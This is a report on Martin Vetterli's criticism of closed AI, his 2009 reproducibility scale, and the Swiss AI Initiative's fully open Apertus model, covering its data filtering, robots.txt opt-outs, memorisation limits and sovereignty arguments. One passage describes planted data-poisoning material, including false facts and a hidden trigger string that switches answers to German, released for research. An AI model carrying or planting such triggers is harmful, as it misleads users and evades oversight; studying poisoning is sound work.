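# Martin Vetterli and the case for open foundation models built by universities

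## Who Martin Vetterli is and what an open model is

Martin Vetterli is a Swiss electrical engineer who was president of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, from 2017 to the end of 2024. In a graduation speech in October 2023, he criticised ChatGPT as a black box in the hands of companies that society does not govern. Two months later, EPFL and its sister institution, ETH Zurich, launched the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme on foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The initiative released its language model, Apertus, in September 2025.

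The case for open foundation models built by universities is that the public needs AI that outsiders can examine and reuse, and that universities can build it. Both claims depend on what "open" means. In 2009, Vetterli and two co-authors published a scale for judging how open a piece of computational research is.

### From wavelets to the presidency

Vetterli was born in Solothurn in 1957. According to EPFL's *Biography of Martin Vetterli*, he studied electrical engineering at ETH Zurich and Stanford, earned his doctorate at EPFL in 1986, taught at Columbia University, then became a full professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He has been a professor at EPFL since 1995, according to the World Economic Forum's *Martin Vetterli*, and ran its laboratory for audiovisual communications.

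His field is signal processing, the mathematics of recording, compressing and transmitting sound, images and other measurements, and he is best known for work on wavelets, which are short bursts of oscillation. Engineers can write an image as a sum of many wavelets, with wide ones for gradual changes in brightness and narrow ones for sharp edges. In a typical photograph, most of the terms are close to zero, so a program can discard them and store a much smaller file with little visible loss. The work had commercial uses. Vetterli is an inventor on about fifty patents, a few of which went to the chip companies Qualcomm and Rambus, and several start-ups came out of his laboratory. He had these ties to industry before he criticized company-owned AI.

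From 2013 to 2016 he headed the National Research Council, the part of the Swiss National Science Foundation that judges applications for the country's main public research grants. EPFL credits him with strengthening the foundation's commitment to open access (papers anyone can read for free) and to open science more broadly. EPFL is his employer, but its account fits what he had published a few years earlier.

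### The 2009 standard

Vandewalle, Kovačević and Vetterli (2009), in *Reproducible Research in Signal Processing*, started from a common complaint. Readers who implement an algorithm from a paper can get different results because the paper leaves out a parameter value or its authors never posted the version of a test image they used. The three authors called research reproducible when everything relevant to it, including text, data and code, is available, so that an independent researcher can get the same results. They credited the idea to earlier work, especially that of the geophysicist Jon Claerbout at Stanford in the early 1990s. *Reproducible Research* (2019), a column on good practice in signal processing, still quoted their wording.

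They also graded reproducibility from 5 down to 0:

- 5: an independent researcher can easily reproduce the results in at most 15 minutes of effort, with standard free tools.
- 4: the same, except that the researcher needs some proprietary software.
- 3: reproduction is possible but takes considerable effort.
- 2: reproduction may be possible with extreme effort.
- 1: it seems that an independent researcher cannot reproduce the results.
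- 0: an independent researcher cannot reproduce them.

Vandewalle and colleagues had two or three reviewers assess each of the 134 papers that *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* published in 2004. On average, the papers scored 84% for describing the algorithm in enough detail, 33% for putting data online and 9% for putting code online. The reviewers only read the papers and did not try to implement them. Missing details often become apparent only when someone tries, so the real situation was probably worse.

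The authors also judged their own work critically, saying that Vetterli and Vandewalle's first two conference papers on super-resolution (building a sharp image out of several blurred ones) would have earned a 1. For one early paper, the group had several versions of the code and no longer knew which had produced the published pictures. Making the next paper reproducible took about a week, and later ones took about a day each because by then they saved everything as they went.

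Three passages in the paper bear on the later argument about AI. The authors thought it reasonable to put publicly funded work online under an open-source licence. They accepted that researchers cannot always publish their data, for instance when a third party holds the copyright or the data are patient records. For a researcher who wanted to found a company on unpublished code, they suggested a compromise in which the researcher would put the program on a web server, let outsiders upload their own data, and send back the results. Outsiders could then test the program but not study or reuse it. Companies now sell access to closed AI models in much the same way.

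### How training works and what a developer can publish

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model trained on text to predict the next piece of text. The developer first gathers an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, filters it, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are random before training.

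Training then repeats one step a vast number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A program computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the text is "Lausanne lies on Lake" and the model gives "Geneva" a probability of 0.1. The error is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.2, it would be about 1.6. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Apertus went through 15 trillion tokens this way. A shorter second stage, using examples of good answers, turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

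A model's developer can separately publish the data, the code that filters the data and runs the training, the settings, and the finished weights. Anyone with the weights and a little code can run the model. But the weights do not include a list of the texts used to train the model, so a company can give away its weights and still keep its data secret.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A closed model is one whose owner keeps both the weights and the training data private. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it from the user's side, as a hidden procedure that turns input text into output text. The procedure may include more than one model, and steps that alter the question beforehand or the answer afterward. A scientist who studies the output cannot tell which part of the procedure produced it.

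Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay secret. Users can run the model on a private machine, see the full set of probabilities behind each word, and train it further on new material. Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight models. However, *Instella* (2025) points out that users cannot repeat the training, study how the mix of data affected the result, or easily check for contamination, in which test questions appear in the training text and inflate the model's scores. Licences can add further limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Llama's restrictive terms and missing training code are why people do not usually count it as open source.

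A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, documentation and the means to reconstruct its training data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as examples, all from the research community.

| What an outsider can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | Only through the owner's service | Yes, on their own machines | Yes, on their own machines |
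| Adapt it | Only as far as the owner allows | Yes, within the licence | Yes, within the licence, and with the original training code |
| Inspect its data | No | Usually not | Yes, directly or by rebuilding the collection |
| Repeat its training | No | No | In principle, given enough computing power |

People still disagree about how much an open model must disclose about its training data. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI. It requires the complete training code and the weights. For the data, BigDATAwire (2024) reported, it requires only enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under the definition's text, this means a full description of all the data and where they came from, with a list of the public sources and where to get them. *Reimagining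 Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for systems that release the data themselves, and describes the weaker requirement as contested.

The 2009 definition is on the stricter side because it calls for the data to be online, but it makes an exception for material under someone else's copyright. Such material was an occasional problem in signal processing, but it makes up a large part of the web pages used to train a language model. Applied to an LLM, the 2009 definition is therefore fairly close to the Open Source Initiative's position that developers should publish the data they are allowed to share and explain exactly how to obtain the rest.

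### The 2009 grades applied to language models

Vandewalle and colleagues wrote their scale for signal-processing papers. The writer of this report, not Vetterli, applied it to language models, and the grades depend on which result someone wants to reproduce.

A simple example is a developer's claim that a model answered 80 out of 100 published test questions correctly. With a closed model, an outsider can check this by sending the questions to the company's service and counting the right answers. That check scores 4 at best, because it relies on a proprietary system, and the score falls to 0 once the company withdraws that version of the model. With downloaded weights, the check scores 5 if the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and perhaps 3 if it needs a rack of specialised processors. Open-weight and fully open models score the same on this check.

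They differ when the outsider wants to repeat the training. A closed model gets 0. An open-weight model gets 1 because its developer has often described the method in a technical report, but nobody can reproduce the model from that description without the data. A fully open model gets 2. All the ingredients are available, but using them at the scale of Apertus takes a supercomputer, which surely counts as extreme effort. No model of that size could reach 4 or 5, however open its makers were, because nobody can train one in 15 minutes.

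Even the 2 is slightly too high. When thousands of processors share a calculation, small differences in the order of additions change the rounding, and over a long training run these differences grow until two runs of the same recipe have different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that published recipes are therefore not fully reproducible, and that outsiders cannot verify that a given recipe produced a given model. It proposes releasing a model together with a checkable record of the entire computation. Vandewalle and colleagues had met a similar difficulty with field experiments, where a repeat can at best be statistically equivalent to the original, and for such work they settled for data that others could reuse. If statistical equivalence is the standard, a second training run succeeds when it yields a model that performs about as well as the first. The announcement of the Swiss model,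 EPFL's *Apertus*, went further and claimed "full reproducibility of the training process", which is true of the recipe but too strong if it means getting the same weights again.

### The Swiss AI Initiative and the people who run it

Vetterli gave his speech on 7 October 2023, and the two institutes announced the initiative on 4 December. The speech may not have prompted the initiative. EPFL's launch announcement, *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, mentions that more than 75 professors had signed up over the previous few months, so the preparations probably overlapped with the speech or came before it. The programme began with ten million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) on Alps, a new public supercomputer in Lugano.

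In October 2024 EPFL and ETH Zurich founded the Swiss National AI Institute as a permanent body, which took over running the initiative. The executive boards of both schools approved the institute, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, which lists Alexander Ilic from Zurich and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche from Lausanne as executive co-directors. Vetterli was still president of EPFL then, so this approval is the clearest formal link between him and the programme. His term ended on 31 December 2024, and Anna Fontcuberta i Morral succeeded him. Apertus came out in September 2025, and version 1.5, which also handles images and sound, in July 2026.

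A steering committee of scientists sets the direction and divides up the computing time, with equal voting power for the two schools. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra as voting members for Zurich, and Martin Jaggi, Antoine Bosselut and Pascal Frossard for Lausanne. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates Alps, sends an observer. Under the committee, groups of professors work on models for health, education, climate, the sciences and robotics, and on general problems such as security and efficient training. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, over 800 researchers from more than ten Swiss institutions take part.

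One of these groups built the language model. Its technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), names Bosselut, Jaggi and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich as leads, and CSCS (2026) lists the same three for version 1.5. Vetterli is neither a lead nor one of the twelve advisers.

He was not the initiative's spokesman either. The quotations at the launch came from Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, Jan Hesthaven, then provost of EPFL, and a manager from the telecoms company Swisscom. Wolfrum, Klimovic and Pierre Dillenbourg of EPFL spoke for the new institute. Jaggi, Schlag, Bosselut and Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, spoke for Apertus, along with two outside partners. The familiar lines about Swiss digital sovereignty or AI as public infrastructure therefore come from other people, though Vetterli might well agree with them. His own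 statements are the 2023 speech and a farewell lecture on 10 November 2025, after he left office. In the lecture's abstract, published in EPFL Alumni's *Honorary Lecture of Martin Vetterli* (2025), he promised his view of the "epistemological challenges" that AI brings to scientific practice.

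## What Vetterli has said against closed AI, and the argument for a public alternative

Vetterli made his most detailed public criticism of company-owned AI in a graduation speech, which he gave in French on 7 October 2023. The text is in EPFL's *Discours Magistrale 2023* (2023). He spent more of the speech on climate change than on AI, and called the climate challenge "real and vital" but the AI challenge "virtual". His remarks on AI are short and partly joking, but they amount to an argument against closed models, though some of its steps have held up better than others.

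### Trust and the black box

Vetterli opened his speech with a line he said every speaker now used, "I did not use ChatGPT to write my speech." He asked why the audience should believe him, and suggested that perhaps it was because he was there in person and represented an institution they respected. He called trust the cement of civilisation and said it was scarce in a computerised world.

Vetterli went on to call ChatGPT a "boîte noire", a black box. People who cannot check a claim usually judge it by what they know of the person making it, and users of a closed model are always in that position. Vetterli did not make this connection explicitly.

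The phrase covers two problems, secrecy and complexity. OpenAI does not publish the weights or training data of the models behind ChatGPT. But even someone who has every weight of a large language model generally cannot work out why it gave a particular answer, because the answer results from billions of small calculations. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but only gives researchers a chance to work on the complexity. Vetterli did not separate the two problems. Anyone who uses his phrase to argue for open models should, because even a fully open model such as Apertus still has the second problem.

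### Correlation, truth and knowing one's limits

Vetterli said the real question about such systems was whether their output was true, and that plausible text did not settle it. The machines take in everything on the internet and find impressive correlations, whereas the task of science is to find hidden causes. For example, a program trained only on records of umbrellas and wet streets occurring together can predict one from the other very well, but it might also predict that banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry.

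This is a fair description of how an LLM learns from text, because the first stage of training rewards only the prediction of the next token, but it describes what the finished model can do less well. The text includes people's explanations of causes, such as that rain makes streets wet, and a model can learn to use those explanations. Like most people who know the same facts, the model has not done the experiments behind them.

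Vetterli then turned to Socrates. The oracle at Delphi had named Socrates the wisest man in Athens, so he looked for someone wiser among the politicians, poets and artisans. They either did not know what they knew or claimed to know more than they did. Socrates concluded that he was the wisest because he knew what he knew and what he did not. Vetterli said that ChatGPT fails this test because it talks a lot but has no notion of truth and cannot tell what it knows from what it does not.

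The claim about truth looks much weaker in 2026, because AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, so an argument that merely sounds right will fail. A human mathematician who uses a checker also gives it candidates to test, and candidates with no connection to the truth would almost never pass. This weakens the possible defence of Vetterli that the checker supplies the truth and the model only supplies candidates. His phrase "no notion of truth" was wrong if it meant that these systems could not find new and correct results.

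The claim about limits has held up better. Statisticians call the relevant property calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 answers she gives with 80% confidence are right. A correct proof is not evidence that a model is well calibrated, because the model may have been just as confident about its failed attempts.

Some engineers at Vetterli's own university have worked on this. ICTjournal's *Des chercheurs de l'EPFL enseignent le doute à l'IA* (2026) describes GOLLuM, a method for planning scientific experiments. It predicts which experimental conditions are likely to succeed and attaches a degree of uncertainty to each prediction, so that a laboratory can avoid expensive failures. GOLLuM therefore passes the Socratic test, though only on a narrow task.

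Vetterli also complained that many users were in awe of ChatGPT and believed it knew everything. In a survey in EPFL's *AI takes root in university curriculum* (2026), 89% of students said they used AI, and 15% said they always checked what it produced. Many of those who don't always check evidently trust it some of the time, though the survey does not show that they think it is always right. In its introduction to the survey, EPFL calls the technology "unreliable, biased, opaque and condescending".

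### Data, ownership and governance

Vetterli's other criticisms apply however capable the models are. He said that they reproduce or even strengthen the biases in huge quantities of data "glanées, pour ne pas dire volées" (gleaned, not to say stolen) from the internet. Whether "stolen" is fair depends on copyright law, which differs between countries, and he did not cite a case. A weaker complaint, that writers usually cannot find out whether the developer of a closed model used their work, holds whether or not the use was legal. Outsiders can test the model's answers for bias, but they cannot trace the bias to data they have never seen.

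Vetterli described AI as a classic case of a technology controlled by listed companies that profit from society, even though society needs to govern it. He added that a near-monopoly made this worse. The term "listed companies" was imprecise, because OpenAI was not listed in 2023, though its main investor, Microsoft, was.

The near-monopoly has also weakened. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme of a conference that EPFL's Center for Digital Trust held in November, notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the leading American model in early 2025. A year later, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart. More competition among companies benefits customers, but it does not give the public a say in how any of them builds its models, which was Vetterli's main point.

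Vetterli does not seem to have been hostile to AI companies in general. In May 2023, he presented an honorary doctorate to Demis Hassabis, the founder and head of DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company (EPFL, 2023).

Vetterli used a pun to argue that AI needs governance. AI models hallucinate, meaning that they state invented things as facts, and every civilised society has ended up regulating hallucinogens, yet AI faced a "pathétique vide de gouvernance" (a pathetic absence of governance). That was a reasonable description of October 2023, before the European Union had adopted its AI Act, but it is less accurate now. The argument is also an incomplete case for public models, because parliaments can require companies to disclose data, test their systems and pay for harm without any university training a model.

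Vetterli's last point was about energy. He spoke of a collision between petaflops, a measure of computing speed, and megajoules, a measure of energy. Computing power had been doubling every 18 to 24 months, while the planet's limits stayed fixed. He pointed to EPFL's work on efficient data centres and its slogan "Think twice, compute once".

This point does not favour public models over private ones, because Alps uses electricity too, and a university that trains its own model adds another large training run. An open model could save energy if enough developers adapted it instead of training their own from scratch, but Vetterli did not make that argument.

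### The step that colleagues added

Vetterli concluded his remarks on AI by telling the graduates that, as scientists and engineers, they were the masters of these technologies and should use them to strengthen the open, democratic and egalitarian society that had educated them. He asked for society to govern AI and for engineers to act responsibly, but he did not say that universities should build models.

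The omission is striking because later in the speech he praised a joint public programme for energy, a new coalition in which EPFL, ETH Zurich and two other federal research institutes, PSI and Empa, would work on green energy and its storage. He called it a good example of the key role an institute of technology can play in a major social problem. Preparations for the Swiss AI Initiative were probably under way, so he may just have been waiting until December to announce it.

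Vetterli had wanted society to govern what companies build, but two other people argued in the launch announcement that EPFL published with ETH Zurich that public institutions should do some of the building. One of them, Christian Wolfrum of ETH Zurich, said that science must take a pioneering role in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". He said this was the only way Switzerland could guarantee independent research and its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to run and control the digital systems it depends on.

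His "only" is too strong, because researchers can do a good deal of independent work on companies' open-weight models without asking permission. But they have no say in whether a company publishes its next model, and open weights are little help with research on training itself. Wolfrum's case is much stronger for that research, since it requires someone to train a model in public view.

Jan Hesthaven of EPFL argued for transparency, saying that everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained, what sort of data went into them and how they arrive at their results. A developer can meet the first two demands by publishing the code and documenting the data, but not the third, because the models are too complex for published files to explain their results. Martin Jaggi, one of the leads of Apertus, later gave a more practical reason in EPFL's *A language model built for the public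 good*, saying that full openness would encourage innovation across Europe and help to attract talented people.

### Vetterli's other statements

Vetterli had made his general case for openness years before the speech, most fully in the 2009 paper on reproducible research. In *The Role of Open in Digital Switzerland* (2017), slides for a talk in his first year as president, he gave four reasons why open science was good for EPFL: visibility gives research a larger impact, scrutiny improves its quality, reuse makes it more efficient, and public access is a matter of fair opportunity. He also quoted John Stuart Mill's view that the purpose of a university is to lay open to each generation "the accumulated treasures of the thoughts of mankind".

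All four reasons apply fairly naturally to a fully open language model. But Vetterli was talking about papers, code and research data, so extending them to AI models is an inference.

One slide was titled "A Prisoner's Dilemma", a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, although everyone would be better off if all did. Scientists can face this dilemma over data, because a researcher who keeps hers private can keep writing papers from it while using the data others share. The slides cite a survey of 1,200 scientists in which 34% published no data and 64% believed they owned the data they generated. AI companies have a similar but stronger reason to keep their data and methods private, because they compete for customers.

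Vetterli began complaining about Switzerland's dependence on others before ChatGPT was released. In 2021, after the pandemic had shown that health authorities were sending data by fax, he told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that the country was "rich, traditional and sluggish". He also complained that it turned to experts abroad when it had an IT problem, according to Swissinfo's *Pandemic is 'wake-up call' for Switzerland, says EPFL president*. This is close to the sovereignty argument that others later made for Apertus, but he was talking about public administration and digital skills, and he said money was only a limited part of the solution.

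By early 2024, Vetterli's main subject was money. He told Beauté (2024), in *Science is a competition*, that EPFL had to take on new subjects such as artificial intelligence, "but there is no budget for that". He said the government's first proposal for funding education and research from 2025 to 2028 was 360 pages long and contained the words "artificial intelligence" once. The interview was on 25 January, the day the government announced that the two federal institutes would get 100 million francs less than expected in 2025.

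A university president has an obvious interest in saying that universities need more money. Vetterli's complaint was about new federal funds for AI. The field did receive some public money, since the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, helps fund the Swiss AI Initiative. It is more telling that the published interview does not mention the initiative, then seven weeks old. AI comes up as one example of a subject that needs funds.

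Vetterli also worried about Switzerland's exclusion from European research programmes. "We can't do research alone in a corner," he said. He was not arguing for national self-sufficiency, whatever his views on dependence on foreign technology.

He had been in Davos the week before. The programme in Swisscom's *AI House Davos 2024* lists him at the opening ceremony on 15 January and, two days later, at the launch of an international network for AI and computing. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024) says the network aims to use AI that is "transparent and accessible to all" to address global problems. His presence suggests that he supported public access to AI computing, but the programme doesn't quote him. Hesthaven represented EPFL's leadership on the Swiss AI Initiative's own panel on 18 January.

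In his last graduation speech, on 5 October 2024, Vetterli asked graduates to join the public debate so that society "doesn't fall victim to AI driven by a profit motive" (EPFL, 2024). He offered AI for the common good as the alternative. EPFL's report of the speech does not include a call for publicly built models, although the initiative was by then ten months old. The abstract that EPFL Alumni published for the honorary lecture of 10 November 2025 lists a history of science, data compression and MP3, followed by AI's influence on scientific practice. It does not mention Apertus, which was released two months before the lecture, and no transcript of the lecture seems to be public.

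Vetterli is not known to have explicitly supported open or university-built AI models, though he may have done so in the French- or German-language Swiss press. On the evidence so far, he criticised closed AI, argued for open science, and led one of the two universities that founded the initiative, but it was other people who made the argument connecting these.

### The sovereignty argument

C4DT defines AI sovereignty as the capacity of a country or organisation to decide how it builds, buys and uses AI, to change provider, and to manage its dependence on others. Advocates of a Swiss model expect hospitals, courts and companies to come to rely on AI. If these institutions use a foreign service, its owner can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it, and the owner's government can forbid its sale. They can keep using a model if they have its weights and the machines to run it. A country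 that has trained one model also has people who know how to train another.

Recent events have made the danger less hypothetical. C4DT points to American export controls that restricted foreigners' access to the most advanced US models in the first half of 2026, and to companies that spent their whole annual AI budget within months. The canton of Ticino, an early user of the Swiss alternative, translates sensitive government documents with an in-house service based on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), so it does not have to send them to a commercial provider.

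In *Sovereign AI and Data* (2026), Thomas Schulthess, the director of the supercomputing centre CSCS, divides the subject into four parts: control of infrastructure, including hardware; data storage and training that follow the law of the land; the development of "local" models; and the authority to operate AI systems. The table applies his headings to three ways of getting AI, though the verdicts are not his.

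| | Closed foreign service | Foreign open-weight model on Swiss machines | Apertus on Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Provider controls it | Swiss-run, with foreign chips | Swiss-run, with foreign chips |
| Data | Users rely on the contract, and cannot check the training data | Users keep their own data, but usually cannot check the training data | Users keep their own data, and outsiders can check the training data |
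| Local model | No | No, though users can adapt it | Yes |
| Operation | Provider can change or withdraw it | Swiss users decide | Swiss users decide |

A downloaded foreign model already gives the Swiss much of what they want. Some researchers at EPFL are pursuing that route. At the C4DT conference, Rachid Guerraoui spoke about running large open-source models locally, straight after Antoine Bosselut's talk on Apertus. Stürmer and Plüss (2025), in *Digitale Souveränität*, welcome the plan to publish the models trained on Alps because publication also supports sovereignty in running AI. They are right, but published weights from anywhere would support it equally.

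The case for training a model in Switzerland therefore rests on the data, the skills, and the risk that foreign developers stop releasing their weights. If they stopped, the copies already in Switzerland would still work but would gradually fall behind. The usefulness of a Swiss model would then depend on its quality, and Salathé (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, says that Apertus does not compare with commercial models, for resource and legal reasons.

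### American chips and Schulthess's reply

The obvious objection is that the Swiss alternative runs on American hardware. CSCS built Alps with two American companies, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, according to Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe's second largest computer*. In the 2023 launch announcement, the two universities promised to protect Switzerland's digital sovereignty, but they also took pride in being the first to run a research facility on Nvidia's new chip. Alps falls short under Schulthess's own first heading. CSCS owns the processors, but Switzerland cannot make them and has no control over who may buy the next generation. A government that restricts model exports might well restrict chip exports at the same time.

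Schulthess replies in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. C4DT similarly describes sovereignty as "strategic autonomy, not independence". For both, sovereignty means being able to choose and to cope, and neither expects Switzerland to produce everything itself.

Timing is one good reason to accept the distinction. A company can cut off every user of an online service within minutes. If the United States banned chip exports, the processors in Lugano would keep working, and Switzerland would have some years to find another supplier before the machine wore out or became too slow.

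That defence is convincing for running an existing model but weaker for training new ones, which takes large numbers of recent chips. Schulthess told Netzwoche that Alps had been practically full from the start, partly because of Apertus. Replacing Alps will be expensive. By the time the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) moved its own computing there, Nvidia's chips cost twice what CSCS had agreed to pay three years earlier, according to PSI's *Merlin-7*.

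Switzerland could also make better use of the AI computing it already has. Sabine Süsstrunk, who chairs the council that advises the government on science, said in ICTjournal's *L'infrastructure IA suisse est trop fragmentée* (2026) that it is too fragmented. Institutions duplicate one another's systems while budgets are tight and computing gets more expensive. She said a researcher who outgrows a local machine in Geneva should be able to move to the Alps supercomputer without rewriting everything.

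Schulthess is willing to accept even less self-sufficiency. In Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, he proposes moving computing capacity abroad and keeping Switzerland's local resources for innovative pilot projects. This is compatible with his distinction as long as the Swiss keep the right to decide what runs on the machines. But it weakens the defence based on timing, because a foreign government could cut off access to a computer on its own territory far more quickly than it could disable one in Lugano.

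## Apertus: where the data came from and which languages it covers

Outsiders can check Apertus's training data, which is an advantage over a downloaded foreign model. The developers say they collected these data responsibly, a bold claim given that most of the text comes from billions of web pages whose authors nobody asked for permission.

### From web page to training text

Hernández-Cano and colleagues relied on existing web crawls. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, through collections that other researchers had already cleaned. For languages other than English they used FineWeb2, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built from 96 of the archive's snapshots, dating from 2013 to April 2024. Penedo's team extracted the text of each page, identified its language, and removed near-duplicates and pages that looked like junk. The Apertus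 team added computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia and some translated texts, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament.

The team then dealt with opt-outs. A website's owner can use a file named robots.txt to list the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Common Crawl obeys the file when it copies a page. But *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports that owners began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers only from mid-2023. The archive therefore still holds older copies of pages whose owners now block AI crawlers.

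The Apertus team therefore applied website owners' later decisions to the earlier copies of their sites. It ranked web domains by how much text they supplied, took the top million for English and the top million for other languages, and fetched their robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a file blocked all crawlers, or any of eleven AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team deleted the blocked text from every snapshot back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

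The team next replaced only three kinds of personal information with neutral markers: email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) and IBAN bank account numbers. A program can find these because they follow fixed patterns. Names and medical histories don't, so an article about a named person's illness would normally have stayed in. The team skipped this step for mathematics and code, where too many harmless strings look like personal data.

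Finally, the team filtered for content. It trained programs to recognise toxic text in nine languages and dropped the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. For the 20 most common languages after English, another program picked out well-structured, informative pages, and the team kept the best third for most of the training and the best tenth for the last fifth. The smaller languages had too little text to select from this way, so the team took a random sample of their pages.

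### How the training limits copying

A language model trained on the same passage many times can learn to reproduce it word for word, which may infringe copyright or expose private information. To prevent this, the team used a method called the Goldfish loss, which changes how the training program computes errors.

The Goldfish loss leaves out the error on about one token in 50. If each word in "The last ferry left Lausanne at dawn with nine passengers" is one token and the program leaves out the error on "dawn", it averages the errors for the other nine words. The model still reads "dawn" before it predicts "with", but the training never rewards it for predicting "dawn" after "at".

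If a user later types "The last ferry left Lausanne at", the model has to predict the next word from what it learned about ferries in general. It might give "noon" a probability of 30% and "dawn" 10%. Once it writes "noon", it has stopped copying the original, and the words that follow may also differ. The program would leave out about ten tokens in a 500-token passage. If the model had a 30% chance of guessing each of them, it would have about a six in a million chance of reproducing the whole passage.

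The method works only if the program leaves out the same token every time the passage appears. Otherwise the model would learn "dawn" from the second copy. So the program chooses using a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each position, which gives the same result whenever those tokens are the same.

To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training text, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the finished model the opening of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The main score was roughly the share of the original that reappeared in the same order. In one typical setting, the larger model scored 0.180 on passages planted 128 times and 0.175 on passages the team had never planted, where the score was above zero because any two English texts share some words. The small difference indicates almost no memorisation. In trial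 runs, the Goldfish loss did no clear harm to the models' other abilities.

The model still largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The web has many copies of these works in slightly different layouts. An extra line break changes the 50 tokens before a word, so the program leaves out different tokens in different copies, and the model learns the tokens left out of one copy from another.

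The same weakness probably applies to modern texts that circulate in many versions, such as song lyrics and news agency reports, though the team tested only old books. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters.

The Goldfish loss also protects only an author's wording. The model still learns the facts and ideas in a text, so the method does not help a writer who objects to any use of her work.

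### What the developers released

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team released each size as a base version, from before the second training stage, and as an instruction-following version. EPFL announced that the licence would be Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. The team also published the training code, the tests, saved copies of the weights from earlier in training, and the data for the second training stage. For the main body of training text, it published scripts that rebuild the collection from public sources.

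An author can, in principle, use these to find out whether the model learned from her website, though she would need help because FineWeb2 alone is 20 terabytes. Researchers can check whether the filters worked as described, repeat the memorisation tests on the same planted passages, and use the weights saved during training to see when the model picked up a fact or a bias.

The release also discloses that the team planted a little false material to study data poisoning, in which an attacker slips text into the training data to change a model's behaviour. The team wrote 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, and 50 conversations meant to make the model answer in German whenever a certain string of characters appeared. It published all of this material, which users of a closed model would have had no way to discover.

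Data provenance covers where a text came from and the terms on which the developer used it. Apertus's records are good on where texts came from, but on terms of use they mostly show that a website's owner had not objected by January 2025.

### Whether an opt-out amounts to consent

Vetterli had complained that AI companies gleaned or even stole their data from the internet. Many rights holders agree. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles without permission, and alleged that ChatGPT could reproduce passages word for word. Fan and colleagues cite a milder view from the Library Copyright Alliance, an American group, which holds that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use but that output too similar to a protected work infringes copyright. On that view, the Goldfish loss matters more than the opt-outs, though for the Times permission matters as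 well.

Under an opt-out, a developer may use a text until someone objects, instead of asking permission first. The Apertus team treated a site's text as usable when it found no robots.txt file. This leaves authors responsible for objecting, and many of them cannot. Whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file, so a freelance journalist or someone who posts on a forum cannot change it. The owner of a website that closed in 2018 can no longer edit its file. The team never checked the files of small blogs outside the top million domains for later changes. Owners who objected after January 2025 were too late for the first version of Apertus, because nobody can simply delete one site's text from finished weights.

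Even an owner who objects in time is only partly protected. Antoine Bosselut, one of the project's leads, told Stéphane Herzog (2025), in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*, that if the New York Times blocked certain crawlers, "we would exclude it as a source for our data". The team can exclude the newspaper's website, but other sites republish its articles. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page made up 0.354% of an English collection before the team applied the opt-outs and 0.267% afterwards, so most of the overlap remained.

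The developers reply that they do more than their competitors. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Geneva in December 2025, Bosselut contrasted Apertus with open-weight models that ignore content owners' rights. The comparison is fair, since owners usually cannot check what those models were trained on.

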